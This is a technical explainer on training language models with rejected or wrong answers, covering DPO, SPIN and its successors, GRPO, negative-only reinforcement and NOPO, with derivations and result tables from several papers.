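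The first logarithm inside the brackets measures how much the probability of the chosen answer has changed since training began, and the second measures the same change for the rejected answer. In the painting problem, the chosen answer could be a solution that ends in 482000, and the rejected answer could be the model's own solution, which ends in 484000. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the brackets contain $0.1 \times (0.69 + 0.69) \approx 0.14$, and the loss falls to 0.63.

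The gradient shows what each step of training does. With $\hat r(y)$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratio of an answer, it is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\bigl(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)\bigr]$$

Training steps against this gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down. Collins's perceptron made the same kind of update but stopped once its output was right. DPO instead scales each update by $\sigma(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w))$, which starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns to rank the chosen answer above the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues report that leaving out this factor can make the model degenerate.

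The constant $\beta$ determines how far the model can move before the push fades. For the weight to drop to 0.1, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of 9 if $\beta = 1$, and by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, if $\beta = 0.1$. For answers of 100 tokens, the larger factor works out to only about 1.25 per token.

Because the loss depends only on the difference, it can fall while both answers become less probable, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out. Likelihood displacement, covered in a later section, can arise this way. The loss also pushes down the probability of the whole rejected answer, including any correct steps before the mistake, unless developers build their pairs from single steps.

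DPO remains in use. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with it for one pass over more than 100,000 pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$. For writing tasks, the developers sampled answers from the model and scored them with a reward model. For safety, they paired the model's ordinary reply with a refusal as the chosen answer. They compared refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote when its system prompt told it to refuse, and adopted the model's own. One likely advantage is that the two answers then differ mainly in whether the model refuses. When a person wrote the refusal, training can also lower the loss by moving the model away from its own style.

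### SPIN: rejecting everything the last version wrote

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced *self-play fine-tuning* (SPIN), which needs no labeller to compare answers. SPIN starts with a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning and reuses the same kind of data, a set of prompts with good answers. The model writes its own answer to each prompt, which becomes the rejected answer, and the dataset's answer becomes the chosen one. The model then trains on these pairs with the DPO loss (Chen and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $\beta$), using the version that wrote the rejected answers as the reference. The new version writes the rejected answers for the next round.

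This procedure doesn't check whether the model's answer is wrong. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the question is how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer opens with a disclaimer about having no current data and then names buses. The model's answer gives exact shares of 55 percent for cars, 23 percent for public transport, 12 percent for bikes and 10 percent for walking. The percentages look invented, and after training the model no longer gave any. But cars may well be the right answer, and training on this pair also steers the model away from that.

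The chosen answers in the main experiment came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by OpenAI's models, although the method is described as using human answers. The model was a version of Mistral-7B already fine-tuned on the same collection. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 prompts and ran four rounds. The average score on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 60.80 after the first round, then to 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16. More than three-quarters of the total gain came from two tests, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). An additional pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the full collection lowered the average to 57.23, so the model seemed to learn something from training against the rejected answers that it could not learn by imitation.

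Longer training on the first round's pairs soon stopped helping, but a second round improved the model further. This could mean that a model learns more from its recent mistakes than from older ones. However, the second round also used a new reference model and twice as many pairs, since Chen and colleagues kept the old pairs and added 50,000 new ones.

A sample from a later round shows the risk of training without a factual check. The prompt asked how economic growth in the town of Horsham compared with that of its neighbours. In the dataset's answer, the assistant says it has no recent data and refers the user to official statistics. After three rounds of SPIN, the model began with a similar disclaimer but then forecast growth of 2.3 percent a year for Horsham and 2.8 percent for south-east England, citing a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC. Its answer before SPIN contained no figures.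 One sample doesn't establish a trend, and the figures might be real, but SPIN would have treated invented figures the same way.

### Where the training leads

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) worked out which model minimises the DPO loss for given sources of chosen and rejected answers. Let $\pi_w(y)$ be the probability that the source of chosen answers produces $y$, and $\pi_l(y)$ the probability that the source of rejected answers does. The two answers are drawn independently for each prompt.

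A short argument leads to their result. Suppose a pair consists of answers $a$ and $b$, and the task is to guess which is the chosen one. The probability that it is $a$ is

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b) + \pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right)$$

The DPO loss is lowest when the model's prediction matches this probability for every pair. That happens when $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ up to a constant, which gives

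$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Chen and colleagues had found the same formula for SPIN, where the previous version of the model generates the rejected answers and also serves as the reference.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the source of chosen answers gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the rejected answers come from the reference model, the ratios of chosen to rejected probabilities are 1/3, 1 and 5. With $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies each reference probability by its ratio, which gives the chosen distribution of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, it squares the ratios first. The products are then 0.067, 0.3 and 2.5, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.02, 0.10 and 0.87.

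| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model and rejected answers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chosen answers | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 2$ | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

At $\beta = 0.5$ the model overshoots and writes C far more often than the source it is supposed to match. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Chen and colleagues used for most of their training, C would get all but about one part in three million of the probability. Real training runs are short and stop long before this optimum, so the formula predicts which way the model moves better than where it ends up.

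The formula also explains how SPIN can work without checking any answer, since the result depends on how often the model gives an answer compared with the source of chosen answers. B is rejected in 30 percent of pairs and chosen in 30 percent, so at $\beta = 1$ its probability does not change. A loses probability because the model writes it three times too often. Antislop's profile compares the frequencies of phrases in much the same way. Training of this kind therefore discourages mistakes that are more common in the model's answers than in the chosen ones. It also discourages correct answers that the model gives more often than they appear in the dataset, and at $\beta = 1$ it does not reduce errors that are equally common in both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset limits the performance the model can reach.

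### SPACE and the triplet method

Repeating the procedure can make the overshoot worse. At $\beta = 0.5$, a second full round would take the model from 0.02, 0.10 and 0.87 back to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a third would overshoot again. Each round that reaches its optimum multiplies the model's distance from the target by $1 - 1/\beta$, where distance is the difference in log-probabilities, up to a constant. The factor is −9 at $\beta = 0.1$, so the swings would grow, and 0.8 at $\beta = 5$, so the model would approach the target slowly from one side. Chen and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 for their last round, noting that a larger value makes training more stable when the model is close to its final state.

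*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the instability to the model's answers becoming too similar to the chosen ones. If the two answers in a pair are identical, the two logarithms in the loss cancel, and the loss is $\log 2$ whatever the model does. The pair then has no influence on training and can't keep the model from drifting. However, two long answers are rarely identical word for word, and Chen and colleagues proved that if the model's distribution matches the target, staying there minimises the SPIN loss. The practical problem is probably the milder one that, as the answers become equally good, more and more pairs push the model in directions that have little to do with quality.

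SPACE gives each answer its own term in the loss. With $r(y) = \log(\pi(y)/\pi_t(y))$, where $\pi_t$ is the previous version, and with one model answer for each chosen answer, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_w)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(-r(y_l)\bigr)$$

This is the loss of a classifier that judges each answer separately, deciding whether it came from the dataset or from the previous version. If both answers are the same, the sum is smallest at $r = 0$, so the pair keeps the model from changing. Wang and colleagues also prove that the loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals that of the dataset. The loss has no $\beta$, so there is no setting that makes its optimum overshoot.

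They compared SPACE and SPIN on Mistral-7B, again with 50,000 UltraChat answers, over five rounds and ten tests. The average score rose every round under SPACE, from 48.42 to 52.43. Under SPIN it peaked at 49.33 in the third round and ended at 48.57, barely above where it started. On GSM8K, SPIN finished three points below the original model, while SPACE finished more than eight points above it. The chosen answers also became less probable under SPIN and more probable under SPACE. Generating three or seven model answers per chosen answer raised the average by about a point in the first round but made no difference by the third.

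The triplet method, T-SPIN, has the same lead author. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, add an answer $y_0$ that the model wrote before the first round. With $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ and $y'$ for the latest version's answer, the loss is

$$\ell\bigl(\alpha\log\pi(y_w) - \alpha\log\pi(y')\bigr) + \gamma\,\ell\bigl(\alpha\log\pi(y') - \alpha\log\pi(y_0)\bigr)$$

Training uses $\alpha = 1$ and a weight of $\gamma = 0.1$. The latest answer ranks below the dataset's answer and above the original one, so it is a negative example in one term and a positive example in the other. Once the model's answers are nearly as good as the dataset's, the comparison with the original answers still provides a training signal.

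T-SPIN also removes the reference model, because with one, the DPO loss can fall even when the rejected answer remains more probable than the chosen one. If the chosen answer rises from a probability of 0.001 to 0.01 while the rejected one falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss falls, but the model is still 40 times more likely to write the rejected answer. Wang and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in nearly half of their samples under SPIN. Removing the reference has a theoretical drawback, though. When the chosen and rejected answers follow the same distribution, the first term of the loss is lowest if all answers are equally probable, so training no longer naturally settles at the dataset's distribution. The short training runs evidently did not go that far.

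Five rounds of T-SPIN raised the average score of the fine-tuned Mistral model that Chen and colleagues had used from 38.56 to 43.47 on a different set of ten tests. SPIN peaked at 41.14 and ended at 40.62. Ordinary fine-tuning on all 200,000 UltraChat answers, four times as many, reached 42.01. Nearly nine-tenths of T-SPIN's gain came from GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions on which the starting model scored only 2.76 percent. When Wang and colleagues removed the comparison with the original answers, the average dipped in the second round and ended at 41.79. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) describes a later method that trains each version of the model against answers from up to three earlier versions.

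### Why rejecting everything can add little

In SPIN, the rejected answers stay fixed for a whole round while the model changes. Pan and colleagues also analysed a version in which the chosen answers are fixed and the current model writes new rejected answers throughout training. They proved that for small $\beta$ this version is almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

The proof uses the fact that penalising a model's own samples indiscriminately has no effect on average. In the example with answers A, B and C, penalising an answer lowers its logit and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. If those probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the logits change as follows.

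| Penalised answer | How often | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| B | 30% | +0.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| C | 10% | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model writes A most often, so A receives the most penalties, but each penalty on A is small and every penalty on B or C pushes A up again. The same cancellation holds for any model, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

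$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

In the DPO gradient, the weight on each pair is close to one half when $\beta$ is small. If every pair has the same weight, the rejected answers cancel out and only the push towards the chosen answers remains. The slight differences in weight leave a weak pull towards the reference model. The gradient is then approximately that of

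$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}\bigl[\log\pi(y \mid x)\bigr] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

whose first term is the loss of supervised fine-tuning.

The result assumes that $\beta$ times the log-ratio stays small, which a small $\beta$ does not guarantee for long answers. It also assumes that the rejected answers come from the current model, independently of the chosen ones and without any selection. If a labeller picks out the bad answers, the cancellation fails and the model learns from the labeller's judgement. SPIN meets these conditions only at the start of each round, when the model is still the version that wrote the rejected answers. After that, it keeps penalising answers that the model may have stopped writing, which causes the overshoot.

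### What mattered in the experiments

Pan and colleagues tested these ideas on Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They took prompts from two public datasets, about 41,600 from UltraFeedback and 4,600 from Open Assistant 2, and collected five answers to each. A reward model ranked the answers. They then trained the model with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, varying one side of the pair at a time. The scores below come from AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare answers with those of a reference system and corrects for length. Each score is the average of three runs.

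| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

Changing the rejected answer moved the score by at most 2.9 points on UltraFeedback and 1.7 on Open Assistant 2, while changing the chosen answer moved it by 10.7 and 5.7. A further experiment separated the effect of the chosen answer's quality from the effect of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers. A wider gap with identical chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, whereas better chosen answers with about the same gap added 7.1 to 8.7.

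This shows that the quality of the rejected answer matters little. It doesn't show whether the source matters, because these rejected answers came from other models and existing datasets. An answer that a reward model scores low is also not necessarily a mistake the Tulu model would make. Researchers are still studying the effect of the source. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) keeps the prompts, chosen answers and training fixed and changes only how the rejected answers are made.

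To test their theorem, Pan and colleagues kept the best answers as the chosen ones and used answers from the model in training as the rejected ones. On UltraFeedback, this method scored 37.6, compared with 35.8 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same chosen answers. On Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. The two methods differed by less than a point on four other tests, which covered knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and following instructions. Most of the improvement over the original score of 12.7 therefore came from imitating good answers. The remaining 1.8 points on UltraFeedback may still be a real effect of using the model's own answers. The 37.6 is also slightly higher than any score obtained with other models' answers as the rejected ones.

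Chen and colleagues found a much larger difference between SPIN and further fine-tuning. One reason may be that their model had already trained on the UltraChat answers, so training it further to imitate them could improve it little. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, removed prompts that their model had seen in earlier fine-tuning.

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues started with pairs that scored 34.5 on UltraFeedback and replaced 10 percent of the data with pairs that included the model's own answers. The score rose to 39.4, the highest in their study. Replacing 20 percent gave 39.2. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80.8 to 82.2 percent, but the TruthfulQA score fell from 58.6 to 56.7. When the chosen answers in the rest of the data were weaker, the same 10 percent raised the AlpacaEval score only from 25.8 to 27.7.

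A gain of almost five points from a tenth of the data seems to contradict the claim that rejected answers hardly matter, but the gain may not come from the rejected answers. Pan and colleagues describe the new material as on-policy rejected answers and say in a note on their data that the chosen answers stayed the same. Their published algorithm works differently. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the best. If this answer scores higher than the original chosen answer, it becomes the new chosen answer, and the original chosen answer becomes the rejected one. Otherwise, it replaces the original rejected answer. If they ran the algorithm as printed, some of the gain came from better chosen answers. Even the model's rejected answers were the best of eight attempts, so they were closer to Winston's near misses than to the model's typical mistakes.

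## Reinforcement learning from wrong answers

Penalising everything the current model writes has almost no effect on average, so a labeller has to pick out the wrong answers to penalise. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the labeller is a verifier, such as an answer checker or a set of tests for a program. The model keeps writing new answers during training, so its negative examples stay on-policy or close to it.

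### From pass or fail to an update

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, has the model write a group of $G$ answers to each prompt. The verifier gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an *advantage*, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group:

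$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

Suppose a model attempts the painting problem eight times and reaches 482000 twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers that of every token in the other six. With only one success in eight, the advantages would be 2.65 and −0.38, so training raises the probability of a rare success more strongly. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

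As in DPO, training against a wrong answer also lowers the probability of its correct steps, because every token in an answer gets the same advantage. *ResRL* (2026) tries to protect the parts that wrong answers share with correct ones.

PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with that prediction. Both algorithms also limit how much one batch of answers can change a token's probability.

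### Two halves of one objective

To find out what the wrong answers contribute, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split the objective in two. With a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the loss for a prompt $x$ is

$$-\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y \mid x) \;+ \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi(y \mid x)$$

They call training on the first sum *positive sample reinforcement* and training on the second *negative sample reinforcement*.

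In theory, the two halves are the same objective. Probabilities sum to 1, so lowering the total probability of wrong answers raises that of correct ones by the same amount. The model in the earlier example writes answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If only C is correct, positive training acts on one answer in ten. It pushes the three logits by −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9, an average of −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09 over all answers. Negative training acts on the other nine. The pushes from A and B partly cancel, and the average over all answers is the same as for positive training.

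Any difference between the halves must therefore come from what this average leaves out. A real run samples only a few answers per prompt, takes several steps on the same batch and often weights answers by their length. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that rewarding a sampled answer takes probability from all others, including correct ones, while penalising one spreads its probability over the alternatives the model already favours. The next section examines this explanation.

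### Training on one half at a time

Zhu and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Each model wrote eight answers to each problem. One run discarded the wrong answers before each update and another discarded the correct ones, so both trained on fewer answers than the PPO and GRPO runs. To measure pass@k, Zhu and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each test problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 64 from Qwen3-4B.

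| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@8 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, positives weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

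Training only on wrong answers, as negative examples, raised pass@1 on MATH from 63.2 to 75.7 percent, within a percentage point of PPO. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved as many problems as the original model.

Training on correct answers alone did almost as well on the first attempt but fell behind with more attempts. With four attempts per problem, the model already scored below the original. With 256, it failed on 8.8 percent of the problems, compared with 3.1 percent before training. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over possible tokens, dropped quickly, while that of the model trained on wrong answers stayed close to the original level. PPO and GRPO were in between.

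The AIME results at 256 attempts are weaker evidence, despite looking more dramatic, because the exam has only 30 problems. The rise from 46.7 to 53.3 percent amounts to two problems.

Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode, in which Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it. Training on wrong answers alone raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 percent and GRPO raised it to 93.9, while training on correct answers alone produced no improvement. The untrained model scored 94.5 percent in thinking mode, so it already had the ability, and training on wrong answers made that ability available in non-thinking mode.

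The last row of the table shows Weighted-REINFORCE, a compromise by Zhu and colleagues that modifies the simple REINFORCE algorithm. It keeps both the positive and negative halves of the objective but multiplies the positive half by 0.1. On MATH, it matched PPO's pass@1 and kept nearly all of the original model's pass@256.

Zhu and colleagues list the limits of these results in an appendix. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates of training on wrong answers, but not with the weighted version. They suggest that some positive reinforcement may be necessary for stability, or that negative training could serve as a warm-up. They worked mainly with Qwen models, which were already good at mathematics, and tested only rewards that mark an answer as right or wrong.

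### Where wrong answers are not enough

Learning from wrong answers turned out to depend heavily on a strong starting model. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on mathematics and logic puzzles with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below are percentages of problems solved on MATH500, a subset of the MATH test, and on the SynLogic puzzles.

| | Before | Both halves | Correct only | Wrong only |
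|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

Both models almost always failed the puzzles at first, and training on wrong answers alone taught them nothing useful. This may be because a penalty mostly moves probability to other answers the model was already likely to give, and nearly all of those are wrong too. A rare correct answer gives training a specific solution to reinforce. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers alone works where the model is already competent, as measured by pass@k. Llama's results on mathematics fit this conclusion less well. Wu and colleagues class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet wrong answers alone produced most of the gain that came from using right and wrong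 answers together.

In December 2025, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) published a broader comparison, *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, and concluded that training needs both halves. They trained three models on mathematics problems:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models in the earlier study, improved with either half alone, but less than with both.
- Qwen3-8B-Base, a general pretrained model, learned from correct answers alone to guess the result without any working. With wrong answers alone, it made no steady progress and sometimes produced garbled text.
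- A DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model became worse with either half alone and improved only with both.

These findings contradict those of Zhu and colleagues less than they might seem to. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps with 16 parameter updates in each, and Zhu and colleagues had also seen long training on negative examples alone go wrong.

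Negative-only training also makes answers longer, because it penalises failed attempts without rewarding short successes. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) tested a variant that lowers the probability of the wrong answer's text without the prompt as context. After 20 steps, the model reflected on its own work 6.5 times as often as before. The answers eventually became so long that they hindered further training.

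Tang and colleagues also varied the weights of positive and negative examples on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Only the ratio between the two weights mattered much, and the model did best on validation problems when positives had half the weight of negatives. Zhu and colleagues had given positives a tenth of the weight of negatives. Both settings favour the negatives, but the right ratio probably depends on the model and on how the algorithm scales its rewards.

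Tang and colleagues' method, A3PO, adjusts the weights of individual tokens. Early in training, it doubles the advantage of the least probable tokens in correct answers and the most probable tokens in wrong ones. The extra weight falls to zero by step 200, because emphasising negatives for longer made training unstable. On Qwen3-8B-Base, A3PO averaged 48.7 percent on five tests. DAPO, the version of GRPO that A3PO builds on, reached 44.1, and Weighted-REINFORCE reached 45.3. Tang and colleagues reported each model at the point in training where its average on these same tests was highest, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

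High-probability tokens in wrong answers are the closest thing in this work to characteristic mistakes, because the model writes them confidently and the answer is wrong. Removing A3PO's extra weight on them lowered its score by 2.4 points on three mathematics tests, and removing the extra weight on low-probability tokens in correct answers lowered it by the same amount. But most of the high-probability tokens in wrong answers are probably ordinary words that did no harm, and the method cannot identify which ones caused the failure.

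Outside mathematics, *From Prediction to Justification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to extract opinions from customer reviews, discarding every fully correct output before each update. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 80.0, compared with 69.1 when the correct outputs were kept. The rewards give partial credit, so a better-than-average wrong output can still become more likely, and the training is therefore not purely negative. The unfiltered run may also have had other problems, since it scored below the 75.8 of a Qwen2.5-7B baseline without this reinforcement learning.

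### When a failure can be trusted and a pass cannot

These methods treat both the verifier's passes and its failures as correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, November 2026) considers verifiers whose failures are much more reliable than their passes. For example, a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes two tests may still fail others.

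This asymmetry was measured by comparing each verifier's verdicts with full test suites or answer keys. The figures are for answers Qwen3-4B gave before training.

| Problems | Check used in training | Failed answers that are wrong | Passed answers that are wrong | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | A few public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | A few public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
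| TACO | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Format and permitted values | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench | The model checks its own solution | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

In ZebraLogic puzzles, the solver uses clues to work out facts such as which person lives in which house. The checker doesn't use the clues and verifies only that the answer has the right form and uses allowed values. For OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, the model rereads its solution and is instructed to reject it only if it finds a specific error that changes the answer. It rarely rejects a correct solution, but it accepts about seven in eight wrong ones.

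The 100 percent figures follow from the design of the checks if the tests are correct, but they are not always correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of repair tests written by language models, in which 61.9 percent of the tests rejected a correct reference solution.

Automatic checkers for mathematics tend to make the opposite error and reject correct answers, such as "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5 percent were correct, most of them rejected because of language, formatting or notation. With such a checker, passes are more reliable than failures, and training only on failures would penalise many correct answers. Negative-only training is therefore a natural choice for code with sound tests and riskier for mathematics with a strict answer checker, although most of the early evidence for it came from mathematics.

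### A loss borrowed from unlearning

Xu and colleagues' method, *negative-only policy optimization* (NOPO), never rewards a pass. It trains on failures with a loss from research on *unlearning*, which aims to remove particular content from a trained model without damaging the rest. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the log-probability of a failed answer since the start of training:

$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta\Delta}\bigr)$$

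Apart from the factor $2/\beta$, this is the DPO loss without the chosen answer. It pushes against the failed answer with strength $2\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. As in DPO, the push fades slowly when $\beta$ is small, and Xu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$.

Unlearning normally works through a fixed list of unwanted texts. Here the model keeps writing new failures, and penalising one may simply make another more likely. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss for each failed answer by the share of answers in its group that passed. If $c$ of the $G$ answers passed, the weight is

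$$\omega = \left(\frac{c}{G}\right)^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma = 1$ by default. For a group of 16, the weights are as follows.

| Answers that passed | Weight per failure | Total weight of failures | Total without the group weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 12 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1 |

The penalty is strongest when about half the answers pass. It is zero when none pass, because there is then no sign that the model can produce a better answer. False passes can still affect the penalty because they count towards the number of passes, but training never pushes the model towards them.

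The group weight is similar to the advantage in GRPO. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so the advantage of a failed answer is $0 - c/G$. At $\gamma = 1$, NOPO therefore gives failures the same weight as Dr. GRPO, but it adds the limit from the unlearning loss and drops the reward for passes.

### What NOPO gains

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with the incomplete checks and tested them with the full suites and answer keys. The 4B model's average pass@16 over the five problem sets rose from 46.9 percent before training to 48.9 with GRPO, 50.7 with Weighted-REINFORCE and 52.9 with NOPO. The 8B model's average rose from 44.9 percent to 48.3, 48.8 and 52.1, respectively.

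The models in these runs were tested on the same problems they were trained on, although the hidden tests and answer keys were kept out of training, so results on other problems are more informative. After training on CodeContests, the 4B model averaged 29.5 percent on three other sets of programming problems with NOPO, 27.7 percent with Weighted-REINFORCE, and 23.3 percent with GRPO, compared with 23.7 percent before training. Weighted-REINFORCE, the simpler method from 2025, thus achieved most of NOPO's gain over GRPO.

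The advantage also depends on how many attempts the model gets.

| Qwen3-4B on CodeContests | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

GRPO is clearly better for a user who takes the first answer, even though it rewards false passes. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's pass@1 was 25.3 percent, slightly below the original model's 26.0, while GRPO reached 29.4. NOPO is useful when something can pick the right answer out of many, but the incomplete checks used in training may not be able to do that.

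With 512 attempts per problem, the NOPO model solved 160 of the 239 CodeContests problems, including all but two of the 122 that the original model had solved. Xu and colleagues see this as evidence that training made the model able to solve new problems. But their sampling method may explain part of the gain. At each position, they sampled only from the 20 most probable tokens, and among those only from the ones that made up the top 80 percent of probability. Training that spreads probability more evenly lets more tokens through this filter. The original model could never use the excluded tokens, however many attempts it had, so looser settings might have let it solve more problems.

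Without the group weight, the unlearning loss did no better than the plain penalty on wrong answers. After training on TACO, the model averaged 38.5 percent on three other sets of programming problems with the unlearning loss and 38.7 percent with the plain penalty. Adding the group weight to the unlearning loss raised the average to 41.4 percent. Xu and colleagues did not combine the group weight with the plain penalty, so the unlearning loss may not be necessary for the improvement.

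It is also unclear how much NOPO gains by ignoring false passes. If false passes were GRPO's main problem, NOPO's lead should be largest where they are most common. But for the 4B model, the lead was largest on CodeContests (6.7 points), where false passes were rarest. On OlympiadBench, almost half of the passes were false, but the verifier caught few of the wrong answers. There, one model scored 0.9 points higher with NOPO than with GRPO, and the other scored 0.5 points lower.

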